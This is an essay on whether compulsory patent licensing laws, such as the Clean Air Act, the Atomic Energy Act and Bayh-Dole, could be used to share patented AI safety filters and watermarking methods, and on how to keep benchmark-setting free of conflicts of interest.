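Section 308 of the US Clean Air Act, which Congress added in 1970, provides for mandatory licensing when a company needs somebody else's patent to meet certain federal limits on pollution from vehicles and industrial plants. US Code's *Mandatory licensing* (2018) sets out the main conditions. The patented technology must not be reasonably available by other means, the company must have no reasonable alternative way to comply, and the lack of a licence must threaten competition.

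Suppose a similar law required American chatbots to catch harmful requests that users had split into innocent-looking pieces, and a small developer could comply only by using the running total patented by Tarn, the fictional filter company. The developer would first have to make a reasonable effort to get a licence from Tarn. If that failed, it could petition the regulator with evidence that it met the conditions. The regulator could then apply to the Attorney General, who could certify the case to a federal court. The court could order Tarn to grant a licence on reasonable terms.

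*Mandatory Patent Licenses* (Code of Federal Regulations, 1994) limits the licences that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may propose. A licence must be non-exclusive, apply only in the United States and allow only the uses that compliance requires. It must also end when it is no longer needed and provide adequate payment to the owner. Each application can cover only one patent, so a company facing a portfolio like SawStop's, with more than 100 patents, might have to prove its case separately for each patent it needed.

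The small developer would also get only the patent licence, not the weights of Tarn's scoring model. The Senate's original bill would have covered trade secrets and know-how as well as patents (Congressional Record, 1970). A statement supporting an amendment by Senator Baker called it "unworkable" to make every industry disclose all its know-how, and the Senate narrowed the bill to secrets in commercial or public use. The law Congress eventually passed mentions only patents.

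That omission is serious for AI because companies protect many safety tools by keeping them secret. A law could require a filter's owner to let others use it through a paid service, but allow the owner to keep the weights secret. That would be easier to accept than forced disclosure, though customers would still depend on the owner's servers and updates.

### Compulsory licences for nuclear power

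The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 contains a broader power. Congress was opening the nuclear industry to private companies and worried that a few firms with experience of government work would use patents to exclude others. Section 153 therefore let the Atomic Energy Commission, after a hearing, declare a patent "affected with the public interest" if the invention and its licensing were of primary importance. Anyone could then apply for a non-exclusive licence. If the owner and the applicant could not agree on a royalty, the Commission had to set one.

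The power over nuclear patents did not require applicants to prove they needed a patent to obey a particular rule. It was limited by date instead, and covers only patents filed before September 1979, which expired long ago.

Agencies have made almost no use of either law. *Public Patent Powers*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, found that neither the EPA nor the Justice Department had ever requested a Clean Air Act licence. It also concluded that agencies had apparently never ordered one under the Atomic Energy Act, although 2001 testimony to Congress left open the possibility of two cases.

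### Why are the powers so little used?

The Clean Air Act's conditions may be part of the explanation. The Act allows a compulsory licence only when there is no reasonable alternative, and a performance standard usually leaves a company another way to comply.

A legal power can also influence patent owners without being used, if they believe the government might use it. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, American officials threatened to invoke section 1498, the law that protects people who use patented inventions for the government, and Bayer halved the price of its anthrax treatment. Similar results are harder to credit to the Clean Air Act's licensing power, because the EPA seems never to have considered using it, even where it might have helped.

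Agencies regularly use section 1498, mostly to protect contractors. A federal agency that wanted Tarn's method for its own chatbots could ask another supplier to build it. The section would not help a private hospital unless the hospital was acting for the government.

No American law gives agencies a similar power specifically for AI safety. *Public Patent Powers* surveyed 68 laws that let officials make decisions about patents and found peacetime compulsory licensing in only three areas: clean air, nuclear energy and inventions made with federal money. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to mark content but gives them no right to a licence for the patents they may need.

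Many university groups work on government grants, so the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which covers federally funded inventions, could matter for some AI safety tools. It lets the funding agency order a licence when health or safety needs require it, among other grounds, but no agency has ever done so. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) refused repeated requests to use this power for Xtandi, a cancer drug that cost $130 a capsule in the United States in 2022, more than six times the Japanese price. The NIH said the drug was already widely available. An agency could give the same answer about a safety filter that was expensive but available to any buyer.

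### Would forced sharing weaken the incentive to invent?

The usual argument for patents, that inventors need a reward, is also an argument against forced sharing, which could discourage safety work more than other work. If a government compelled licences only for safety methods, a developer choosing between a better filter and a faster chatbot would have a reason to choose the chatbot, because it could keep that to itself. A company might also keep its safety methods secret instead of patenting them.

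The usual reply is that owners still get paid, because both American laws require a licensee to pay the owner a royalty, which can be generous enough to reward a useful invention. The owner can no longer refuse to license competitors or set its own price. An official royalty might still be too low, though, because a regulator sees the cost of developing the method that worked but not the cost of the failures before it.

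*Public Patent Powers* cites research by Moser and Voena suggesting that American innovation increased after the government licensed German patents it had confiscated in the First World War. This is evidence that sharing can help the companies that receive a technology. It is weaker evidence of how inventors respond when they know in advance that they may have to share, because the German owners could hardly have planned for the confiscation.

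The NIH's experience is closer to that question. From 1989 to 1995 it put a clause in some of its agreements that let officials ask whether a drug's price was reasonable. It dropped the clause after companies argued that it discouraged them from working with the agency. Researchers later found that the NIH had averaged a similar number of agreements a year before the clause as during it, which weakens the companies' argument. But the NIH had not used the clause consistently, so the comparison is inconclusive.

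On balance, a narrow power to compel licences seems worth having for AI safety. It should apply only when the law requires a result that others cannot reasonably achieve without the owner's method, and the owner should receive a proper royalty. Developers could then expect to keep control of most inventions, and a regulator could set a high safety requirement without giving one company control of the market.

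### Limiting bans and watching who writes the test

A regulator can sometimes protect users of a patented method without ordering a licence. The US International Trade Commission can bar imports that infringe a patent, but it may refuse to do so when a ban would harm public health, competition or consumers. It has refused on those grounds three times, in cases about equipment for making fuel-efficient cars, devices for nuclear physics research and hospital beds for burn patients. In each case it found that buyers had no adequate alternative. In another case it delayed a ban to give chip makers time to switch to a different material.

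The US Trade Representative can also overrule the Commission. In 2013 it blocked an order that would have stopped Apple from importing some iPhones and iPads that infringed a Samsung patent. The patent was essential to an industry standard, and a ban would have let Samsung exclude a competitor for following that standard. Samsung could still seek a remedy in court. This power concerns imported goods, so it might help a camera maker with a patented watermark in its hardware but would do little for a company offering a filter over the internet.

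Competition authorities have more scope to act. They have made compulsory licensing a condition of approving mergers and settling antitrust cases, according to *Public Patent Powers*. Large security companies are buying the firms that test and guard AI systems, so a merger review may be the best opportunity to require a new owner to keep licensing a tool to its rivals.

Authorities also need to watch how companies write the tests. The signatories' task force will advise on benchmarks for the EU Code, and several of its potential members make watermarks. Google, for example, would gain from a benchmark that focused on the alterations its SynthID watermark survives best. Excluding Google's engineers would be a mistake, because they know a great deal about how watermarks fail. The Commission could instead take two steps that the FAA did not take with Honeywell when writing its terrain warning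 rule: require anyone proposing a benchmark to first declare their relevant patents and products, and have researchers with no product to sell check the proposal.

### Letting the public read the standard

Technical standards will affect what Article 50 requires, because under the Act a company's marking is judged partly by the state of the art "as may be reflected in relevant technical standards". If people can't read a standard, companies can't reliably follow it and critics can't show that it is too weak. Bontcheva and colleagues call for open standards for watermarks and for the interfaces between detectors. Their Code is public, and anyone may use its icon for labelling deepfakes.

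Their rules on detectors are more permissive. A company may publish a specification from which anyone can build a detector, preferably with reference code, but it may instead release a program or run a service on its own servers. With the specification, a newspaper could check confidential pictures on its own computers instead of uploading them to the service and having to accept the answer.

Regulators could require companies to publish the test procedure, the pass mark and the error rates for each kind of alteration, and let them keep only the keys, the networks and some of the test pictures secret. Requiring every company to publish a full specification would be a mistake while image watermarks depend on secret networks. A rival could use the published procedure to find out where its own watermark fell short. Publication would not give the rival permission to use a patented method, so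 it would have to come with a licence whenever the standard left no other way to comply.
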